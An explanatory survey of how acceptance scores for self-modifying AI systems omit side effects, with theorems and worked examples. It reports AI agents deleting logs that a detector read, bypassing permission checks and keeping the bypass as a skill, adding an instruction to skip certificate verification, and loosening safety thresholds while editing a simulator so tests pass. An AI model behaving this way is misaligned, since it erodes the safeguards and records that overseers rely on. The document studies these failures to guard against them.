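# Side effects left out of the score used to accept changes to an AI system

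## What it means to score a change to an AI system

A self-modifying AI system can change its own code, instructions or learned parameters. In a related setup, a separate program makes the changes and people only start it. Both produce more candidate changes than people want to review, so an automatic rule selects which ones to keep, usually based on a single number such as a benchmark result or an estimate of future reward. That number reflects the effects its author thought to include. A change may also have other effects, such as deleting a log or loosening a permission. If these don't affect the number, the rule will still keep the change when its other effects score well enough.

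The change can be to almost any part of a modern AI system. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists model parameters, prompts, memories, tools and workflows. It gives the example of a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs software) that keeps submitting untested patches. This problem can be fixed at very different depths in the system. One repair adds a line to the agent's prompt telling it to run the tests first. Another changes the rule that selects examples for the agent's next round of training. A deeper repair rewrites the procedure that revises that selection rule.

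Much of the published work changes only the harness, meaning the prompts, notes, tool code and rules around a fixed model. Retraining the model takes far more computing power.

### The loop

The system before a proposed change is called the parent, and the system after it is called the child. A proposer, often a language model and sometimes the parent itself, suggests the change. The child runs on a set of tasks and receives a score, which an acceptance gate uses to keep or reject the child. A child that passes becomes the next parent.

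In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) write the gate as a function $G(H, H'; B)$ that returns "accept" or "reject", where $H$ is the parent's harness, $H'$ is the child's, and $B$ is a fresh batch of tasks that both attempt. Their simplest gate, which they call greedy, accepts the child if it solves more of the batch than the parent does. A stricter gate requires the difference to pass a statistical test. Others add a condition about harm, for example that in a sample of audited tasks, the child did no damage that the parent avoided.

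A system can apply its score after it accepts a change. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent that rewrites its own code. Their program archives every child agent that compiles and can still edit a codebase, however poor its benchmark result. It uses the score later, when it picks the next parent from the archive. It picks agents with higher scores more often and agents that already have many children less often. Someone checking such a system therefore has to find every place where it uses the score, because the accept-or-reject rule accounts for little of the selection here.

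### The score, and why some people call it an energy

A scoring functional is a rule that takes a whole proposed change to an AI system and returns one number. Mathematicians call such a rule a "functional" when its input is an entire function or a similarly large object, and here the input may be a thousand-line edit or a new set of weights. If $c$ is the change, $E(c)$ is its score. Authors call the score an energy or a cost when lower is better, and a utility or a fitness when higher is better. Negating a utility $U$ gives an energy, $E = -U$.

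"Energy" here means a number to be minimised, not a physical quantity such as heat or electricity. The term comes from physics through a shared equation. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026) explains this for the related phrase "free energy": an agent that trades expected value against a penalty for departing from its habits solves the same minimisation problem as a physical system at a fixed temperature, with $-U$ in place of the energy. An author may still include the child's power consumption as one term in $E$.

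The strictest form of score is provable gain. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a theoretical program whose utility is the total reward it can expect from now until the end of its life:

$$u = \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_{\tau = t}^{T} r(\tau)\ \Big|\ s, Env\Big]$$

Here $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$, $T$ is the end of the machine's lifetime, $s$ and $Env$ are the current states of the machine and environment, and $\mu$ is the probability distribution that governs what happens next. The machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite gives a higher $u$ than leaving the code unchanged.

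Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice for most changes and use a benchmark score instead. Over 80 rounds, their agent's success rate on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks drawn from open-source repositories, rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

A benchmark score can also carry terms for cost and speed. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, used this utility to pick which version of their agent would write the next one:

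$$U = 0.5\,p_{\text{score}} + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \tfrac{p_{\text{cost}}}{\$10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \tfrac{p_{\text{time}}}{300\text{ s}}\right)\right)$$

The three inputs are the benchmark result on a scale from 0 to 1, the dollars spent and the seconds taken. A run that hits the time limit loses half its utility. The weights determine how much of one input makes up for another. Saving thirty seconds on a problem adds 0.025 to the utility, the same as raising the benchmark result by five percentage points.

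Loss is another common choice of score. In autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent edits the script that trains a small language model and tests each edit with a training run of exactly five minutes. The score, according to the blog techntrek (2026), is validation bits per byte, which is roughly the number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text held back from training. Lower is better, and the agent runs about a hundred experiments a night. The score doesn't measure how well the same model would do after a week of training.

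*The Explosion Afraid of Itself* (Buteau, 2026) scores an agent's changes to its own model with the same formula as its other actions. The formula is expected free energy, which comes from active inference, a theory in which an agent picks actions by the observations it expects from them. Expected free energy is the sum of risk and ambiguity. Risk measures how far the outcomes the agent expects are from the ones it prefers, and ambiguity measures how uncertain its observations would be even if it knew the state of the world.

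### Channels, and what it means to omit one

A channel is a pathway by which a change to the system produces an effect someone cares about. Sort the effects of a change $c$ into two groups. Let $x(c)$ stand for the effects that enter the score, and $y(c)$ for other effects that matter to somebody. People judge the change by some valuation $V(x, y)$ that depends on both. The score depends only on the first:

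$$E(c) = f(x(c))$$

So $E$ does not depend on $y$, and two changes with the same $x$ get the same score, whatever they do to $y$. The pathway that leads to $y$ is then an omitted channel.

Two hypothetical edits to an agent each save 12 seconds per problem and leave benchmark success and dollar cost unchanged. The first stores the contents of open files so that the agent need not read them again, and the second stops the agent from writing a log of what it did. Each edit raises $U$, the utility used by Robeyns and colleagues, by $0.25 \times 12/300 = 0.01$, the equivalent of two percentage points on the benchmark. The two edits therefore score the same, even though after the second nobody can reconstruct why the agent did something such as delete a file.

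The example is close to the real design. Robeyns and colleagues call observability, people's ability to oversee everything the system does, a key safety measure. They gave their agent an overseer, a language model that by default reviews the running agent every 30 seconds and can cancel its work. They also let the agent edit its own oversight mechanisms, and $U$ has no term for whether those mechanisms survive. They note that a developer could add safety tests to the benchmark set, which would bring some of this into $p_{\text{score}}$.

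"Constant in $y$" means constant when $x$ stays fixed. The score can still respond to $y$ indirectly. If missing logs make the agent worse at diagnosing its own failures, its benchmark results may fall a few rounds later. That lowers the score through $x$, but the score still doesn't measure how useful the logs were to a human investigator. The score can also correlate with $y$. If most children that do poorly on the benchmark also write poor logs, high scores will go along with good logs for a while. But no term in the formula keeps the two together once a proposer finds an edit that worsens the logs without lowering the score.

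Hard conditions fit the same scheme. Requiring the child to compile amounts to assigning infinite energy to any child that doesn't, so a channel that the gate checks separately counts as part of the score here, at least to the extent that the gate checks it. Omitting something from the score is not a defect in itself, since every usable formula leaves out nearly everything. An omission causes loss only under further conditions, one of which is that the proposer can produce changes that give up $y$ for $x$.

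### Omission, bad measurement and manipulation

People often confuse omission with other faults in a score. In the logging example, the clock is accurate, the benchmark is sound, and the agent has tampered with neither. The score is correct about everything it counts, but it leaves out a side effect.

Bad measurement means counting the right thing but getting the wrong value. Robeyns and colleagues had a benchmark that asked the agent to find where a symbol was defined in a codebase, and they attributed its low scores to poor data, since some of the answers were in uninstalled external libraries. Chance can also make a score wrong. When So and colleagues gave their greedy gate edits that do nothing, it accepted 36 per cent of them, because a 40-task batch will often favour one of two equivalent systems. Language models acting as judges also make systematic errors. Gong, Bi and colleagues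 (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, cite studies in which such judges favoured answers for their position, length or style.

Manipulation means that the system itself changes the data its score is computed from. A child might edit the file that holds its test results, or write log entries for checks it never ran. The usual term "reward hacking" covers manipulation but also some cases of bad measurement, in which a solution exploits a flaw in the measurement without tampering with it.

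Omission is a separate problem from bad measurement and manipulation. If the score were measured perfectly and the system could not tamper with the measurement, those two problems would disappear, but the score would still leave out the same effects. Autoresearch already has a sensible guard against manipulation, since the agent may edit the training script but not the evaluation code. This does not help with an effect that the evaluation code never computes. A larger batch of tasks would not help either if the score still recorded only time and success.

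A real incident can both cause a side effect and interfere with the measurement. If a detector reads the logs, as in a Darwin Gödel Machine run that So and colleagues mention, deleting the logs also disables part of the measurement.

### The 2016 statement, and what self-modification adds

The idea of an omitted channel goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which called it the problem of negative side effects and credited earlier informal discussion of "low impact agents". In the paper's example, a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, and it will probably knock over a vase of water that stands in the way. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the robot could also damage the electrical sockets or the walls, and no one can list every disruption in advance. The paper generalises that an objective covering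 one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment", so an agent that optimises it may cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage at the task.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" distinguishes side effects from reward hacking, such as a cleaning robot disabling its own vision so that it finds no messes. It also compares side effects to the frame problem, an old difficulty in describing the world to a computer with logic. A description of an action must somehow convey everything the action leaves unchanged.

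Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be bad on average, because the present state of the world partly reflects what people want, and a disturbance tends to move the world away from that. In an AI system, this argument is convincing for a permission check that an engineer added on purpose, but much weaker for the rest of a rough first version. Many disturbances to such a version, like the deliberately minimal agent Zhang and colleagues started with, are improvements.

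A change to the system also goes on affecting every later task, whereas a broken vase is a single loss. Gong and colleagues compare two coding agents that find the same way to bypass a permission check. One uses it once and doesn't save it. The other saves it as a reusable skill, earns high task scores with it and applies it in later work. A model trained on records of that work may then learn to do the same. Zhang and colleagues similarly warned that if the benchmarks fail to capture properties such as safety, the loop in their own design could amplify misalignment over successive generations.

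The box-moving robot can disturb the furniture around it, while a system that edits itself can disturb its logs, its permission checks, the proposer of its next change, and sometimes its evaluator. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment on Hyperagents, a system that can modify both a working agent and its own procedure for improving that agent. The experimenters planted tasks that used self-signed security certificates, which ordinary software rejects. The system added a standing instruction to skip certificate verification. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on new, harmless tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

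A self-edit can destroy something without any immediate effect. For example, removing a safeguard that duplicates another may cause no visible harm until the other fails. So and colleagues stress that a gate's decision reflects only how the harness behaves under the current model.

In other respects, an AI system is easier to deal with than a room full of furniture. Developers can read the exact text of a code edit, run the parent and child on identical tasks, and store the parent. Restoring the parent undoes the edit, but not whatever the child did in the meantime, and somebody has to notice the loss before the parent can be restored.

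## When an omitted effect turns into a loss

An edit that stops an agent from writing its logs doesn't lower the score, and raises it only if logging was using up time or money. Selection by score favours such an edit only when the omitted effect competes with something the score counts. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this competition mathematically and shows when it leaves people worse off. In the paper, the "human" who sets a goal stands for any designer, and the "robot" that pursues it stands for any AI agent. For a self-modifying system, the robot is the whole loop of proposer and acceptance gate.

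### The model

A state of the system is a list of $L$ numbers, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, each measuring an attribute that people value, such as speed or the readability of logs. The true value $U(s)$ is continuous and strictly increases with each attribute. The score, or proxy, $\tilde{U}$ depends on only $J < L$ of them. In the earlier notation, the scored attributes are $x$, the omitted ones are $y$, and the energy is $-\tilde{U}$.

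Attributes compete for a limited resource. A state $s$ is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so more of any attribute uses up some of the resource. In an AI system, the resource could be running time, money or prompt space. Each attribute also has a lower bound $b_i$. The robot can move the state along any continuous path of feasible states that eventually brings $\tilde{U}$ to its highest feasible value, or raises it without limit if it has no maximum.

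This set-up comes from the economics of contracts. A contract is incomplete if it doesn't specify the intended behaviour in every situation, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argued that a misspecified reward function is the same problem. People leave gaps in both contracts and scores by mistake, or because the thinking and drafting, or the engineering time, would cost too much. They also leave out contract terms that would be hard to enforce and values that are hard to measure in a score. The economists Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that agents shift effort towards the tasks an employer can measure, a result that *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies to AI.

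The analogy is weaker in one respect, because law and custom fill the gaps in human contracts. An engineer told to make a program faster usually knows that the audit log should stay. A language model proposing edits may also tend to keep the log, but if it occasionally proposes an edit that drops it, a gate that only compares two scores will accept that edit when it scores higher.

### Why omitted attributes fall to their minimum

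Theorem 1 in the paper applies to any score that is continuous and strictly increasing in its $J < L$ attributes. If the state settles at a point $s^*$, then $s^*_k = b_k$ for every omitted attribute $k$.

The proof is short. Suppose some omitted attribute ends above its minimum, so that $s^*_k > b_k$. Lower it by a small amount $\varepsilon$. Since $C$ rises strictly with every attribute, this frees some of the resource, and since $C$ is continuous, some scored attribute $j$ can rise by a small amount $\delta$ without breaking the limit. The new state is

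$$s' = s^* - \varepsilon\, e_k + \delta\, e_j, \qquad C(s') \le 0,$$

where $e_i$ is the list with 1 in position $i$ and 0 elsewhere. The score ignores $s_k$ and rises with $s_j$, so $\tilde{U}(s') > \tilde{U}(s^*)$. But $s^*$ was supposed to have the highest feasible score, which is a contradiction.

Without the shared resource, lowering $s_k$ would free up nothing to raise the attributes in the score. The score also has to keep rising with those attributes. If it levels off, as a pass mark does once every test passes, optimizing it no longer pushes $s_k$ down. In the utility that Robeyns and colleagues used, the benchmark term stops at 1, but the time term still rewards every second saved. The robot also has to reach the maximum, since the theorem describes only the end point. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, points out that the theorem gives no rate, so it can't be used to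 work out how many rounds the decline takes.

The theorem also doesn't require the end point to be bad. Whether it is depends on $U$.

### A worked example

The numbers below are illustrative, and the example takes its form from the paper's example of a feed that recommends content. A hypothetical AI system has four attributes: task success, speed, safeguard depth (how many independent protections stand between a mistake and harm) and readability of logs. The system's true value is the sum of all four. None can go below 0, and their squares can total at most 100. The score counts only success and speed. The system starts slow and not very capable, but well protected and easy to inspect.

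| Success, speed, safeguards, logs | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Here success and speed rise together while safeguard depth and readability fall together. The early changes are good ones. Near the start, giving up one unit of safeguard depth or readability adds about seven units of success or speed, because the attributes are squared in the limit they share, so a unit of a high attribute uses more of that limit than a unit of a low one. At (5, 5, 5, 5) the exchange is one for one. By (7, 7, 1, 1), adding one more unit of success or speed means giving up seven units of safeguard depth or readability, and the earlier gain in true value is gone. Raising the score by the last 0.14 points then lowers true value by 1.86 points.

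The score rises from 2 to 14.14 without a dip, so someone watching only the score can't tell when the true value began to fall.

The loss is limited here because the omitted attributes cannot fall below 0. Once a system has no safeguards and its logs are unreadable, these attributes cannot get any worse. Other quantities can fall far below 0, such as the owner's financial balance when an unprotected system loses money.

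### When the loss has no limit

By Theorem 2, optimisation makes things arbitrarily bad when the set of feasible states ($C(s) \le 0$) worth at least $u$ is compact for every number $u$. Compact here means closed and bounded, so going far enough in any direction leads to states that are either infeasible or worth less than $u$.

If the condition holds, then for every $u$, every incomplete score of the kind described and every omitted attribute $k$, there is a threshold $B$ such that optimisation ends with a true value of at most $u$ whenever $b_k < B$. If the condition fails, this guarantee does not hold for some incomplete score and some route to its maximum.

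The argument extends the exchange in Theorem 1. By compactness, some state has the highest score among feasible states worth at least $u$. Trading a little of attribute $k$ in that state for more of a scored attribute raises the score, and the new state is feasible as long as $b_k$ is low enough. So the highest score overall must belong to a state worth less than $u$.

An example from Neth shows how the lower bound on an omitted attribute affects the outcome. Two attributes obey $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, neither can go below 0, the true value is $x + y$, and the score is $x$ alone. Maximising the score gives $x \approx 4.25$ and $y = 0$. If the system starts at (3, 3), the true value falls from 6 to 4.25. If it starts at (2, 2), the true value rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25, even though $y$ has fallen to its minimum. If $y$ can instead go as low as $-10$, the best $x$ rises by only 0.07, but the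 true value drops to about $-5.7$.

Neth concludes that compactness is in one way too weak, because it doesn't establish a loss for the lower bounds a system actually has. He also finds it too strong, because it rules out any true value that has a lower limit, even though such values can suffer the same kind of loss. Both criticisms seem right. The theorem supports a warning about attributes that can get far worse, but not the claim that every incomplete score ends in disaster.

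### When omission does no harm

If an omitted effect doesn't compete for resources with what the score measures, the score doesn't favor changes that make it worse. For example, clear variable names in an agent's code take no running time, so a score based on success, cost and speed gives no advantage to an edit that makes the names less clear.

Competition can also be harmless if the exchange stays favourable throughout. In another of Neth's examples, the limit is $x + y \le 5$, the true value is $x + 2y$ and the score is $y$. Optimisation removes all the $x$ it can, and people gain from every step because each unit of $x$ removed makes room for a unit of $y$ worth twice as much.

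Sometimes the omitted effect improves along with the measured ones. As *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains, economists call two tasks complements if effort on one makes further effort on the other easier, and substitutes if it makes it harder. Readable logs and benchmark success are complements only until the agent learns to find its bugs from a compressed format that no person can read. A link seen in ordinary versions of the agent may therefore fail in the highest-scoring ones. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the outcome of heavy optimisation depends on how often very large gaps occur between the goal and the measure.

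The harm is also limited when little value is at stake in the omitted effects. If the true value is the score plus the omitted effects, and those effects can lose at most $R$, then a change that raises the score by $g$ can lower the true value by at most $R - g$. In the worked example, the omitted attributes start with 14 points in total and the score gains 12.14, so the true value can fall by at most 1.86, and it falls by exactly that amount. The bound is useful when someone can estimate the most a channel could lose.

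A little optimisation may help where a lot does harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, proved a version of this, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They penalise the agent for departing from the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true reward. However little information about people's preferences goes into the score, there is some score and some positive amount of optimisation that beats those policies on average, provided those policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out. The theorem doesn't show how to find the right amount, which depends on the starting point. In the worked example, a system that starts at (5, 5, 5, 5) loses from the first step.

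### Two remedies and their conditions

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two ways to prevent the loss. One is to hold the omitted attributes at their starting values. The designer defines the score as the true value calculated with those attributes fixed. As long as they stay fixed, every gain in the score is an equal gain in true value.

This remedy can prevent improvement. In the worked example, keeping safeguards and logs at 7 each uses 98 of the 100 units, and the remaining 2 are only enough to keep success and speed at their current level of 1 each. The true value stays at 16 when it could have risen to 20. The remedy also requires a system to leave unchanged many attributes that nobody has listed, which the authors call a fundamentally difficult problem.

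The other remedy is to update the score at regular intervals. At each update the human looks at the current state and either gives the robot a new score or switches it off. The guide is what the authors call sensitivity,

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i},$$

the true value gained per unit of resource spent on attribute $i$. If the score covers the $J$ attributes with strictly the highest sensitivities, then small enough improvements in the score also improve the true value. In the example the sensitivity of attribute $i$ is $1/(2s_i)$. At the start it is 0.5 for success and speed and about 0.07 for the other two, so scoring success and speed is right. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four equal 0.1, and the human should stop.

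The guarantee holds only if the robot is efficient, meaning roughly that it gives up an omitted attribute only as far as the gain in score requires. An agent that deletes a whole logging module to save a second, when changing one line would have been enough, is not efficient. Without this assumption, the worst case is so bad that the safest choice is to switch the robot off at once. The robot must also move slowly enough between updates to stay within the region where the guarantee holds, and it must not interfere with the updates.

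Combining the remedies does better. At each update, the score covers the most and least sensitive attributes, and everything else stays fixed. If $U$ is concave and $C$ is convex, the process converges to the best feasible state. In the example, trading safeguard depth for success moves the pair from (7, 1) to (5, 5) and raises the total from 16 to 18. Trading readability for speed then raises it to 20.

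All of this assumes that the human can judge the sensitivity of attributes missing from the score. The assumption is reasonable for log quality, which a reviewer can inspect even if no formula measures it, but it fails for an effect that nobody has thought of.

### Real changes are discrete and few

The model assumes that a system changes smoothly and for as long as necessary. A real gate accepts or rejects whole edits, and a run may contain only a few dozen accepted ones. This is a fair objection to applying Theorem 1 directly, since the proof depends on a small exchange. Suppose a permission check takes a millisecond and an edit can only keep it or delete it. Deleting it saves too little time to affect any benchmark, so there is no exchange and the score doesn't consistently favor deletion, although a noisy gate may still accept the deletion by chance.

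Discrete changes can also make things worse. From (5, 5, 5, 5), a single edit could remove all the safeguards and put what that frees into success and speed. The score would rise from 10 to 12.25 while the true value fell from 20 to 17.25. Such a jump also breaks the condition on speed, so the next update would come too late.

If each accepted edit in the worked example adds half a point to the score, the true value peaks after 16 edits and returns to its starting level after 24. A run of 80 rounds, like the one by Zhang and colleagues, could end on either side of the peak, and the model can't be used to determine which.

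*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers a finite set of states with values between 0 and 1 and a score that may be wrong about a fraction of them. If people rate no state as a perfect 1 and don't value all states equally, an error about one state is enough for the worst outcome. The paper's example is a railway junction with two switches and four settings. A score can be correct about three settings and still be highest for the fourth, in which the trains collide. A larger sample of tests doesn't remove the problem in the paper's continuous model either, because a score can closely match the true value on nearly every state and still peak in the small region where it doesn't.

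Cross and colleagues prove only that some disastrous score exists, and they say they have no estimate of how likely training is to produce one. Their results are weaker than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, which covers every incomplete score that meets its conditions.

Marklund and colleagues also work with discrete policies and outcomes, and ask how much information a safe score must contain. Their lower bound is

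$$I(r^*; \hat{r}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\text{att}}(o)}\; d_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar{V} + \bar{\sigma}/2)\big).$$

The left side is the number of bits that the score $\hat{r}$ carries about the true reward $r^*$. On the right, $p_{\text{att}}(o)$ is the chance that a capable agent aiming for outcome $o$ can bring it about. $V^\dagger$ is the level below which performance counts as catastrophic, and $\bar{V}$ and $\bar{\sigma}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises the best score written with no knowledge of people's preferences. The last factor, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far that uninformed result is from the safe level. If the agent has at most a one-in-a-million chance of bringing about any outcome it aims for, the bound is at least a million times this factor.

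One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent exploits an omitted channel by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger them. It also edits the simulator so that the tests still pass, which is manipulation.

The bound makes the strong assumption that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about another. A second version lets outcomes within a group share a value but keeps the groups independent. But someone who has learned that deleting a security log is bad can guess the same about deleting a permission check. The theorem also assumes an agent that knows its environment and finds the best policy in it, which is much more than a search over a few dozen edits achieves.

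Adding the missing attributes to the score doesn't guarantee safety. Cross and colleagues study scores that rise with every attribute people value but trade them off at the wrong rates. They prove that optimising some such score leads to a true value of $\eta$ or less if and only if there is a state worth $\eta$ or less in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse. In the worked example, the least valuable state of that kind is (10, 0, 0, 0), worth 10. Milder errors lose less value. If the score counts all four attributes but gives safeguards and logs a tenth of the weight of the others, optimisation ends at a true value of about 15.5, below the starting 16. The optimised system is better than the original only if that weight exceeds one seventh of the others'.

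## Finding what a written formula cannot see

Correcting a score's weights doesn't account for effects that have no weight. But if the score is written as a formula, a reader can find many of these effects before running anything, because the formula shows what the score depends on.

### A reading procedure

1. List the arguments of each term, meaning the quantities that its value depends on. If an argument is a prediction or a test result, trace it back to whatever produces it. The arguments of a benchmark score are the things the evaluation code reads.
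2. List the assumptions that remove a dependency. They often sit in the text around the formula, in phrases such as "independent of" or "held fixed".
3. Look for changes to the system that leave every argument as it was.
4. Write down two specific changes that get equal scores and have different consequences. One of them can be "change nothing".

The last step guards against false alarms. A change that leaves the score alone and matters to nobody isn't an omitted channel.

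Even a quantity in the formula can stop affecting the score. Robeyns and colleagues cap their cost term at $10 per problem, so an edit that raises the cost from $12 to $50 leaves their utility unchanged.

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Actual effectiveness*, gives an example that suits the third step. Suppose a rule forbids a self-modifying AI to change the code of its utility function. The rule checks only that code, so the AI could edit the probabilities it multiplies by its utilities and still pass the check. After that edit, the utility function may no longer affect the AI's choices as it did before.

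### Expected free energy and its arguments

Buteau, an independent researcher, proposes that an agent price changes to itself by expected free energy, the sum of risk and ambiguity. His agent holds a model of the world with four parts. Perception, $A$, gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state of the world. Dynamics, $B$, describe how actions change the state. Preferences, $C$, describe the observations the agent would like to have, and $D$ holds its prior beliefs about the starting state. For a plan $\pi$ and a future time $\tau$, the score is

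$$G(\pi,\tau) = \underbrace{D_{\text{KL}}\big[Q(o_\tau \mid \pi)\,\|\,\tilde{P}(o_\tau)\big]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s_\tau \mid \pi)}\big[H[P(o_\tau \mid s_\tau)]\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

Here $o$ is an observation, $s$ a hidden state, $Q$ the agent's predictions and $\tilde{P}$ its preferred distribution of observations. Risk is the gap between the predicted and preferred distributions. Ambiguity is the entropy $H$, or uncertainty, of the observation in each state, averaged over the states the agent expects to be in.

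Buteau adds the agent's own model to the list of hidden states, so rewriting the model becomes one more action. The agent has preferences only over observations and no built-in preference for staying as it is, so any penalty for modifying itself has to come from the two terms.

The ambiguity term penalizes unpredictability. An agent with limited computing power can't simulate its successor exactly, so it stays unsure what the successor would observe. Buteau derives a lower bound of $c\,d^2$ on this extra uncertainty for small changes, where $d$ is the distance between the old and new perception and $c$ is a positive constant. But $P(o \mid s)$ depends only on $A$, so a change to dynamics, preferences or prior beliefs adds no ambiguity. In his tests, the ambiguity measured for such changes was about $10^{-16}$, which is rounding error.

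Risk has to account for everything else, and it does so indirectly. A changed model leads the successor to choose different actions. The current agent predicts what it would observe after those actions and compares that with its preferences. The tests used toy agents with 28 to 1,738 parameters, and the risk measurements used the smaller ones. The average added risk for a large change by an agent with accurate beliefs was as follows:

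| Part changed | Added ambiguity | Added risk (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Perception ($A$) | yes | −0.00039 |
| Dynamics ($B$) | none | 0.000017 |
| Preferences ($C$) | none | 0.0068 |
| Prior beliefs ($D$) | none | 0.00034 |

A change to preferences added about 400 times as much risk as an equally large change to dynamics. Buteau puts the noise in his set-up at roughly 0.001, and only the figure for preferences is clearly larger than that. He writes that the added risk is positive for every part, but his results show a negative average for perception in five of six conditions.

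He also ran an agent that seeks empowerment, meaning influence over what it will later observe. Its changes were mostly in dynamics. They added almost no ambiguity and at most about 0.0001 in risk.

### Two changes with the same expected free energy

The most important removed dependency is in Buteau's fourth assumption. The bound on ambiguity requires the agent's current plan to give nonzero probability to every state where the new perception differs from the old. If the plan gives such a state no probability, he writes, the change has no observable consequence there and the agent is "correctly indifferent" to it.

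A hypothetical agent watches a server room and never expects a fire. A proposed edit would leave it unable to tell smoke from clear air. Ambiguity is an average over the states the agent expects, so fire has zero weight and the edit doesn't change the ambiguity. The agent's plan stays the same, so its predicted observations and the risk do too. The edit therefore gets the same score as making no change. If the agent instead gives fire a one-in-a-million chance and has two possible observations, the edit adds at most $10^{-6} \times \ln 2$, or about 0.0000007 nats, of ambiguity.

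The agent's indifference is correct here only if the agent is right about fires and never adopts a plan for which they matter. This gap is especially serious because many safeguards exist for states that nobody expects. The toy tests couldn't expose it because Buteau raised every probability in the models to at least 0.05 before rescaling, so his agents always assigned every state some probability.

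In both terms, $Q$ stands for predictions by the agent's current model, so the score penalizes only harm that this model predicts. This gives a second pair of edits that the score cannot distinguish. Suppose the model wrongly treats database backups as useless. One edit leads the successor to skip backups, and another leads it to skip a step that really is useless. If both save the same amount of time, the current model predicts the same observations after each, and the scores are equal.

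An agent's log is not part of $A$, $B$, $C$ or $D$, so neither bound applies to an edit that stops the logging. Such an edit changes the risk only if the agent has preferences about an observation that depends on the log.

### Buteau's replies and limits

Buteau considers it a strength that the penalties are uneven. They are largest for changes that would remove the agent's ability to observe or alter its goals, and he argues that an agent can revise its dynamics and prior beliefs without doing either. An agent does need to be able to learn about the world without a large penalty. But it also uses its dynamics and prior beliefs to make the forecasts from which it computes risk. After a change to its dynamics that carries only a small penalty, the successor may forecast no harm from a further change that the original agent would have rejected.

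To handle repeated changes, he has the original agent evaluate the whole planned series with its own model. The bound on ambiguity then grows with the cube of the number of steps, if the steps are equal and all go in one direction. If each successor instead evaluates only the next step with its own model, splitting a change of size $d$ into $n$ equal steps reduces the bound from $c\,d^2$ to $c\,d^2/n$. The result on repeated changes also relies on perception, where the measurements are clean.

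He acknowledges a foreseen drawback, which is that an agent with a bad model resists corrections that would help, just as an agent with a good model resists changes that would damage it. He makes an exception for preferences because the outside world contains no correct preferences for the agent's to match. That is reasonable, but the agent still needs its dynamics to predict what new preferences would lead to.

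The cost also falls for an agent that expects to fail, since a drastic change may then lower its risk. Buteau thinks this is right for an agent that shares its stakeholders' goals, because they would be in the same crisis. He says the possible reduction in risk was 100 to 400 times as large for such agents as for the others, but the averages he lists for each model size give ratios of only about 30 to 130.

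He states several other limits. The argument assumes that the agent starts out aligned, and the same penalty would also discourage a change towards better alignment. It doesn't cover outsiders who tamper with the agent. Current deep learning systems lack the architecture it requires. He measured the predicted penalty for changes but didn't test whether an agent would actually avoid changes with high penalties.

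### Modification independence

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, asked when an agent that can rewrite itself at every step will leave its goals alone. In their model each action has two parts, a move in the world $\check{a}_k$ and a choice of the policy $\pi_{k+1}$ that will select the next action. The agent they recommend values an action, after a history $h_{<k}$, by

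$$Q(h_{<k}a_k) = \mathbb{E}_{e_k}\big[\,u(\check{h}_{1:k}) + \gamma\, V^{\pi_{k+1}}(h_{1:k}) \,\big|\, \check{h}_{<k}\check{a}_k\big].$$

Here $e_k$ is the percept, or input, the agent receives, $u$ is its current utility function, $V$ is the value of what follows under the new policy, and $\gamma$ discounts the future. The mark over $h$ means the history leaves out all record of self-modifications.

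They proved that if the first policy is optimal by this value, every later policy the agent adopts will also choose optimal actions by the original utility. This result depends on the agent judging the future by its current utility function. In their example, a chess-playing agent discovers that a bug in its text interface lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. An agent that judges the future by whatever utility function it will then have makes the replacement. The recommended agent doesn't, because its successor would play worse chess.

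The marks in the formula show which dependency has been removed. A function is modification-independent if it gives the same output for any two histories that differ only in their self-modifications. Everitt and colleagues assume this of both the utility function and the agent's beliefs about its next percept. They assume it of utility because some self-modifications are useful, such as one that speeds up the code, and a utility function that penalized all self-modifications would block these too. They call the assumption about beliefs mainly technical, and reasonable if the agent's internals have enough integrity that percepts can't depend on self-modifications.

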